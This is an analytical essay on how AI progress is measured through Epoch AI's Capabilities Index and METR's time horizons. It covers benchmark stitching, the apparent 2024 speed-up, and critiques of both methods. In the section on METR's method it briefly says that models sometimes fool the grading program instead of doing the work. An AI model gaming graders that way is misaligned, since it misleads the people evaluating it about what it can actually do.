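The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any rise in estimated capability over time isn't built into the method.

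The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling them all while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The ECI uses the same formula but, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the WinoGrande-based scale equals about 24 ECI points.

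These anchors also fix the gain between those two models, released about 14 months apart, at 20 points. The benchmark results determine only how other gains compare with that one.

### How much depends on the slope

Suppose test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model X scores 88% on A, which puts its ability at 2 units. X scores 27% on a harder test, B. A newer model, Y, takes only B and scores 73%. Y's lead over X depends on B's slope.

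| Slope of B | Difficulty of B | Capability of X | Capability of Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 units |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 unit |

If we assume a slope of 1 for test B, X is one unit below B's difficulty and Y is one unit above it. If we assume a slope of 2, each distance is half a unit, so the same scores imply half as much progress from X to Y.

Researchers can estimate B's slope from other models' results if enough models take both tests. If a third model, W, scores 95% on A, which puts it at 3 units, it should score 50% on B if B's slope is 1 and 73% if the slope is 2.

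But W is close to the ceiling of test A, where small errors in its score matter a lot. If W scored 93% on A instead of 95%, its predicted score on B would be about 40% with a slope of 1 and 54% with a slope of 2. A score of 50% on B would then fit a slope of 2 better, instead of a slope of 1. A few faulty questions on A could cause this two-point error.

Real benchmarks differ in slope by more than this. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Both have a difficulty of about 145 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

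### The trend in the joined scores

Plotted against release date, the leading models' estimated capabilities lie close to a straight line. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 ECI points.

This average doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. The researchers repeated the calculation 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

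To look for signs of coaching, the researchers also compared nine benchmarks on which at least one major AI developer had published its own results with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. These results make it unlikely that developers had greatly inflated their scores on the tests they advertise. They are weaker evidence about coaching in general, because training on mathematics or code may raise scores on both groups.

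Epoch AI has kept adding models to the index. The table shows some of the record holders in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
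| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The record has risen since. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a best score of 173. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models lead the index. If the recent trend had continued, the record in early December 2026 would be about 169, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. A score of 173 is above the estimate but within that interval.

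The scores of existing models also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's early analysis and 153.3 in the September data, and its own page now lists 155. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Epoch AI's October newsletter gives it 166. New benchmark results or changes in method can cause such shifts. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a recent change that gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

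Three points equal about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. That hardly affects a trend over several years, but it matters a lot when judging whether the newest model is ahead of that trend.

### The change of pace in 2024

The rate of 0.55 units a year averages over a slower period and a faster one. When the researchers let the trend line bend once, it fit best with the bend at April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling that the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

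Epoch AI repeated the analysis with models from December 2021 to December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using two standard measures that penalise the extra flexibility, and the bent line scored better on both. Epoch also resampled the record-setting models at random 2,000 times. The bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one measure and about 80% on the other.

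The size of the change is much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, on which progress would have sped up gradually.

Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and after the end of the interval for its date. The method may explain the early date, because it fits a line that bends but has no gaps. If the record jumped in September 2024, the line would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level.

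One entry probably also made the bend appear earlier. Epoch's first analysis had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The newer data list the May version and a September version separately, with scores of 127.2 and 132.7.

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since o1-mini. The reasoning line also starts almost five points above the non-reasoning line.

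The figure of 6 points a year averages two very different years. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year apart and differ by only 0.3 points. In the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6, which is not far below the pace of reasoning models. So progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived, or without them. Alternatively, the flat year could be an error, because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide.

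### The years before 2023

The early data are a bigger problem for a claim about five years. The standard index leaves out models released before 2023 because few of them have enough benchmark scores. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* added the earlier models back, the average pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The bend moved to the middle of 2024, and the speed-up shrank slightly, to about 1.7 times.

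To reach back to December 2021, Epoch AI had to accept early models with as few as three benchmark scores, although all the record holders had at least four. It could not go back further because only two models from 2019 and 2020 qualified. Some of the estimates are very rough. Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a Microsoft and Nvidia model that set the record in January 2022, has a score of 110 with an interval from 94 to 127, which is almost as wide as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

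In Epoch's data, only six record-setting models come before the bend. The first four date from before 2023 and appeared within about three months, during which the record rose from 104 to almost 119. Over the next two years it rose only 8 more points. The pace of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 therefore combines a burst with a near standstill, and the burst may only reflect which models people happened to test. Epoch AI urges caution about ECI estimates from before 2023.

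The early scores also conflict with many people's impressions. On the extended scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, but the first step impressed many users more. The researchers suggest that the second step felt smaller than it was because OpenAI released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also think the early estimates may be unreliable.

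The index is therefore reasonably good evidence about the period from 2023 on, which covers less than four of the disputed years. For 2021 and 2022, it shows little more than that models improved.

### Did the models speed up, or did the tests change?

Lewis suggests that the faster rise in 2024 may instead come partly from the new tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the tasks that reasoning models should be best at.

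Lewis calls the underlying problem measure endogeneity, meaning that the tests depend on the models they measure, because test authors design them to distinguish between current models. If test authors had responded to the same models with different tests, the index might have shown a different trend.

According to Lewis, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The fitting penalizes extreme values, which also shrinks the slopes. Without that penalty, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the older ones.

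Steeper tests don't necessarily create a false speed-up, because the fit estimates each test's slope and corrects for it, as it could with model W above. But the correction depends on every benchmark following the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched, and Lewis doubts that they do. If the curves have different shapes, a change in the tests can show up in the fit as a change in the models.

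A change in what the tests cover could distort the index even if the curves were right. In a hypothetical example, models gain one unit a year in both knowledge and reasoning until 2024, then half a unit a year in knowledge and one and a half in reasoning, so the average gain is still one unit. If the tests weighted the two skills equally before 2024 but gave reasoning 80% of the weight afterwards, measured progress would rise to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.3 units a year.

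That is a speed-up of 30%, even though the average didn't change. A shift in subject matter could easily explain part of the near-doubling. To explain all of it by itself, the new tests would have to measure only reasoning, and models would have had to almost stop gaining knowledge.

Education researchers have the same difficulty when they join tests for different ages to measure children's progress over many years. Lewis notes that, depending on the method, progress seems either to speed up or to slow down as children get older, and that there is little evidence to show which result is right.

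Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the change on four measures:

- the ECI
- time horizons, as measured by the evaluation group METR
- an index of mathematics questions
- an index based on WeirdML

Epoch fitted eight kinds of line and curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study doesn't establish exactly how fast progress became. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of a speed-up.

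WeirdML, the exception, fits Lewis's explanation because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it didn't undergo the change in tests that the ECI did. The mathematics index underwent a smaller change. The only one of its main benchmarks from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others, and Lewis thinks the index's bend may be smaller than the ECI's.

Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that developers haven't concentrated on training models to work under WeirdML's limits of five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Results from one benchmark with such a short early record aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

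The agreement among the other three measures is weaker support than it seems. The mathematics index shares most of its benchmarks with the ECI, and Lewis argues that time horizons join easier and harder tests in a similar way.

Random noise could also produce an apparent acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated data in which capability rose at a constant pace. The method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record. When the simulated pace did double, the method usually detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise.

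A false-alarm rate of 38% means that the method raises an alarm in 38% of cases where there is no acceleration. The chance that a given alarm is false also depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand and how often the method detects real ones. If someone initially thinks an acceleration is 50% likely and assumes the method never misses a real one, an alarm should raise their estimate to 1 ÷ 1.38, or about 72%. The real data showed a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the alarm threshold of 2. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

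Epoch's later comparisons of straight and bent lines guard better against noise, but they start from the index scores, so they can't show whether the tests distorted those scores. The simulation doesn't show this either, because its artificial tests became harder at a constant pace, while Lewis suspects that the real ones became different kinds of tests.

The best evidence that progress sped up comes from individual tests, which don't have to be joined to others. For example, the scores of OpenAI's models on Mock AIME jumped in 2024. Neither a change of tests nor a badly estimated slope can explain a jump on one fixed set of questions, so progress in competition mathematics very likely became faster that year.

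Epoch AI and Lewis hold similar views on the separate question of whether progress in general became faster. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, so progress on harder-to-grade tasks may not have sped up as much.

None of this supports the claim that models have improved by about the same amount every year. If the index is a good scale, the pace roughly doubled in 2024, although it has been fairly constant since then. If it isn't, the index's straight lines are not evidence of a constant pace.

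### Several scales instead of one

A single capability score hides large differences between models, even on tasks that benchmarks cover. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, but worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

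Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. It scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, although it beat Fable 5.1 on the overall index. A model may therefore set an overall record without setting one in the field a user cares about.

The four-axis version of the index gives each model separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. A benchmark can draw on several of these skills at once, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicts held-out scores much better than a single scale does, which is good evidence that one number doesn't capture all the differences between models' abilities.

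However, four scales need far more data than one, and the table of results was only 6% full. When the researchers used the scores alone, repeated runs produced different sets of skills, so they had to add assumptions to get a consistent answer. One was that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. This assumption is sensible, and the data can override it, but it makes the fitted scores poor evidence that models have steadily improved.

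The benchmarks that most clearly define the scale for older question-answering tests have no results from models released after mid-2024, so they can't show whether recent models have improved at such questions.

With enough data, separate scales could show whether the change in 2024 affected every skill or mainly reasoning, the main question the single index leaves open. To get that data, testers would have to run current models on the old benchmarks and old models, where they are still available, on the new benchmarks.

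## Whether human working time gives a better measure of progress

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR, a research non-profit, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of time horizons has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

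A time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work on its own. When models succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than a person.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. Of these, 66 were very short, 157 came from a collection called HCAST, and five were machine-learning assignments from RE-Bench. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

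METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

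Each model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model fooled the grading program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes only the size of β.)

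Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The table shows the chance of success for other task lengths.

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
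| 8 hours | 14% |

The first row shows the model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The log-odds of an 80% chance are about 1.39, and dividing by the slope gives 2.3 doublings. Halving one hour 2.3 times gives about 12 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks may therefore be reliable only on much shorter ones.

A model with a 50% success rate rarely has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

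METR measures the pace of progress by plotting the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along this line. If the best horizon goes from one hour to four hours in eight months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months.

### The trend through three sets of tasks

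The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks and models released since 2019, beginning with GPT-2. The longest horizons had doubled about every seven months.

By the end of that year, the best models could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the grading was faulty. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the doubling time for three periods.

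| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. Growth is faster in more recent periods on both sets of tasks, which agrees with the ECI's change of pace in 2024. But the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks. A doubling time of 109 days means horizons grow about tenfold a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold.

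The new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The revised doubling times lie within the old margins of error, but those margins allow for a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

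This version soon became too easy as well. In early March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says it was so wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. Models did worse on some tasks METR tried that need human judgement. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

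These figures don't form a single series. The 12-hour horizon from March and the 27-hour horizon from November come from different tasks, and the first is very uncertain. Comparing them would give a misleading doubling time of about seven months, roughly twice METR's figure. It would be equally wrong to call the change in doubling time from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) a slowdown. Human time gives every version of the test the same unit, but a model can still have different horizons on different sets of tasks.

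### How uncertain a single horizon is

In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depended on its statistical choices. It had just corrected a mistake, an unnecessary penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Because the penalty had raised those horizons and tended to lower the horizons of weak models, it had made growth look slightly faster than it was.

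Oddly, failing very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a minute, but even strong models sometimes fail such tasks. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

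| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| With every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| With private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Leaving out the public tasks cut its horizon by 40%, but changed the horizon of most other models by only 5% to 10%. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on similar optimisation tasks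 elsewhere.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, since some tasks are among the longest only because somebody overestimated them.

METR tried to correct for noise in the task times by adding more noise, seeing how the models' horizons changed, and projecting the pattern back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. As a cruder check, METR counted every task recorded as longer than eight hours as exactly eight, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

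Most of these changes lower the best models' 50% horizons, though generally not below METR's published intervals. Many also raise the 80% horizon, sometimes doubling it, because a steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The choice of tasks alone often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

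In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, admits to having no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous record.

### Why the doubling time is more certain

An error that multiplies all the recorded task times by the same factor changes every model's horizon but not how quickly horizons double. Suppose METR's testers were slow, and every task really takes a skilled person half the recorded time. Every measured horizon would then be twice as long as it should be, so a rise from one hour to four would really be a rise from half an hour to two hours, which is still two doublings.

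The most direct check is a forum post from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

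An error in measured task length changes the doubling time only if the error grows or shrinks with task length, and it matters far more over shorter periods. The long-run trend covers a range of about 10,000 to 1 in task length, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR had the short tasks right but recorded the longest ones at twice their true length, there would really have been 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer. A rise from one hour to eight is only three doublings. If the true end point were four hours, there would be two doublings, and the doubling time would be 50% longer.

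The recent speed-up may be mismeasured, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, raised the same concern. If METR consistently misjudges how long these tasks take, it could also be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, which can't be tested with METR's public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true pace of progress would be faster than the chart shows.

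Some critics think the method produces the steady trend. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. This criticism has some merit. If a test had ten tasks for every doubling of task length, and models solved them from shortest to longest, every ten newly solved tasks would double the horizon, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Solving new tasks at a steady rate would then look like exponential growth.

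But the method doesn't guarantee steady growth. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the growth over time is an empirical finding. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the horizons would have stopped rising. The objection applies better to the choice of tasks, which determines how much the horizon rises when a model solves a few more of them.

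We can be confident that horizons have grown very fast, but not that their doubling time has been constant. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola that rises towards infinity. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to the January 2026 data and found that they did about equally well, even though they give very different forecasts.

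### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Even an exact doubling time would not show whether progress is steady, because moving from three-hour tasks to six-hour tasks may not take the same improvement as moving from three-minute tasks to six-minute tasks.

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for models rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They analysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks and replaced the straight line between time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others:

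log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The only constraint on f was that it never fall as tasks get longer. The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the models than tasks that take a few minutes.

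Going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in ability could therefore carry a model across most of the first range. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, each increase would count as almost two years of progress.

Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For most individual models, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the flat stretch comes from the models combined.

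Even so, when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores, α, to minutes, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR fits a straight line that doesn't account for the flat stretch, and a model's results on all the other tasks largely determine where that line sits. The chart may be a better record of ability than of the time horizons it is supposed to show.

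This supports the trend, because it means the flat stretch did not create the growth on METR's chart. But it also brings back the problem of scale. The ability scores come from a version of the Rasch model, so a steady doubling of METR's horizons is roughly a steady rise on a log-odds scale. Michell and Lewis dispute whether equal steps on such a scale are equal steps in ability.

Lewis suggested that the chance in a model's answers might justify treating those steps as real distances. METR's data offer limited support for that. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the apparent chance in the success rates comes from differences between tasks of the same length, some of which a model can do and some of which it can't.

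Lewis also objects to how METR combines its short and long tasks. METR wrote the very short tasks separately and timed people on them differently, so when a model's horizon passes from one group to the other, the change of tests could be mistaken for a change in the models, as with the ECI. METR can reply that leaving out the very short tasks changes its horizon estimates by less than 10%. Kwa adds that the slope of the long-run trend is similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

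These replies make it unlikely that the seam created the overall growth. They are weaker evidence on whether progress sped up, because that requires comparing early models, which could do little beyond the short tasks, with later models that had nearly mastered those tasks. Kwa concedes that the uncertainty becomes extremely wide without the short tasks. The seam matters less for the pace since 2024, because by then the leading models already had horizons of several minutes or more.

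At the top of the scale, doublings of the time horizon no longer correspond to equal gains in ability. A model that did as well as people on tasks of every length would arguably have an infinite horizon. To reach that point, the horizon would at some stage have to grow faster than exponentially, even if models' underlying ability rose at a constant pace. Faster growth in horizons could therefore mean that models are nearing human level on these tasks rather than improving faster than before.

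### Whether human time measures difficulty for models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objects to using human working time as the vertical axis. He argues that the time a person needs for a task does not reliably show how hard it is for a machine. People take much longer than a calculator to multiply two long numbers, but they recognise a friend's face instantly, which computers could not do for decades.

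On METR's own tasks, the time a person needs is a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI models. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures alone, and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Tasks that take people equally long could still differ a great deal in difficulty for the models.

For other kinds of tasks, the relationship between human working time and difficulty for models can be weak. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether models could do it. Kwa writes that the reason is still unclear. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that many computer-use tasks that take people under half an hour are also hard for models. Anyone reporting a time horizon therefore has to state the kind of task it refers to.

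Nathan Witkin makes a more practical case in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. Readers nonetheless treat the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

METR accepts much of this. It usually had about four attempts per task, and most of its testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were also new to the work. Someone who already knows a company's code would often be faster, so METR suggests comparing its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade.

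The complaint about the testers casts more doubt on the horizons than on the doubling time, because testers who were too slow by the same factor on every task would inflate every horizon equally and leave the slope unchanged. The complaint about realism is harder to answer, because adjusting the human times can't show how models would do on work that METR left out.

The 50% mark is also open to criticism, because few employers would hand over a job to someone who fails half the time. Kwa agrees that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. METR uses 50% because it is the easiest point to estimate. Estimating a 99% horizon reliably would require around 300 very different tasks in each length range, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and Moss argues that METR's 80% figures are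 off by a factor of about ten.

Kwa raises another problem that the statistical checks can't address. As with other benchmarks, the choice of tasks depends on what current models can do. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, and developers can train on very similar ones. To avoid overstating what models can do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, which Kwa considers hard.

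## Whether the trend extends to hard-to-grade tasks and real work

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a program can grade. If scores on such tasks overstate what models can do, as the artefact view holds, models should lag on other work. They might do worse at it today (a difference in level) or be improving at it more slowly (a difference in rate).

Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 16 hours in programming and 20 minutes in another field, which is 48 times shorter. If both horizons double every four months, the other field stays about 22 months behind programming. If the other field's horizon doubles only every eight months while programming keeps its pace, the ratio between the two horizons also doubles every eight months and reaches 384 after two years.

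### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and one number can't determine both a model's horizon and the slope of its curve. For those benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

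Some of the human times are rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions from MATH. For Mock AIME, he estimated how long each question should take based on the exam's length and his experience taking the real AIME four times.

In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer, through its screen or a web browser, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other tasks. Part of the lag may have come from a narrow weakness in using the mouse. In one of the two computer-use tests, more than 75% of the failures its makers examined involved inaccurate clicks.

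Driving was the exception, with a horizon that took about 20 months to double. METR counted an hour of Tesla's Full Self-Driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. Driving was the only field where METR used data from real use instead of a benchmark, so the result fits the critics' view. But the data come from one company's product, drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead.

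This comparison shows that fast growth wasn't limited to METR's own tasks. But it is a poor test of whether rising scores only reflect which tasks are easy to test, because a program can check the answers in nearly all the benchmarks. METR concedes that researchers may also choose fields where they expect progress soon. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

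METR's original study rated tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. This evidence covers only a fairly tidy set of tasks, since the longer ones averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15.

### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026 METR added tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

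The first task was to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. The second was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people. The models clearly did worse on these judgement tasks than on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where Kinniment and colleagues found that they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

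Models showed some improvement at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5 and other new models. This is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run.

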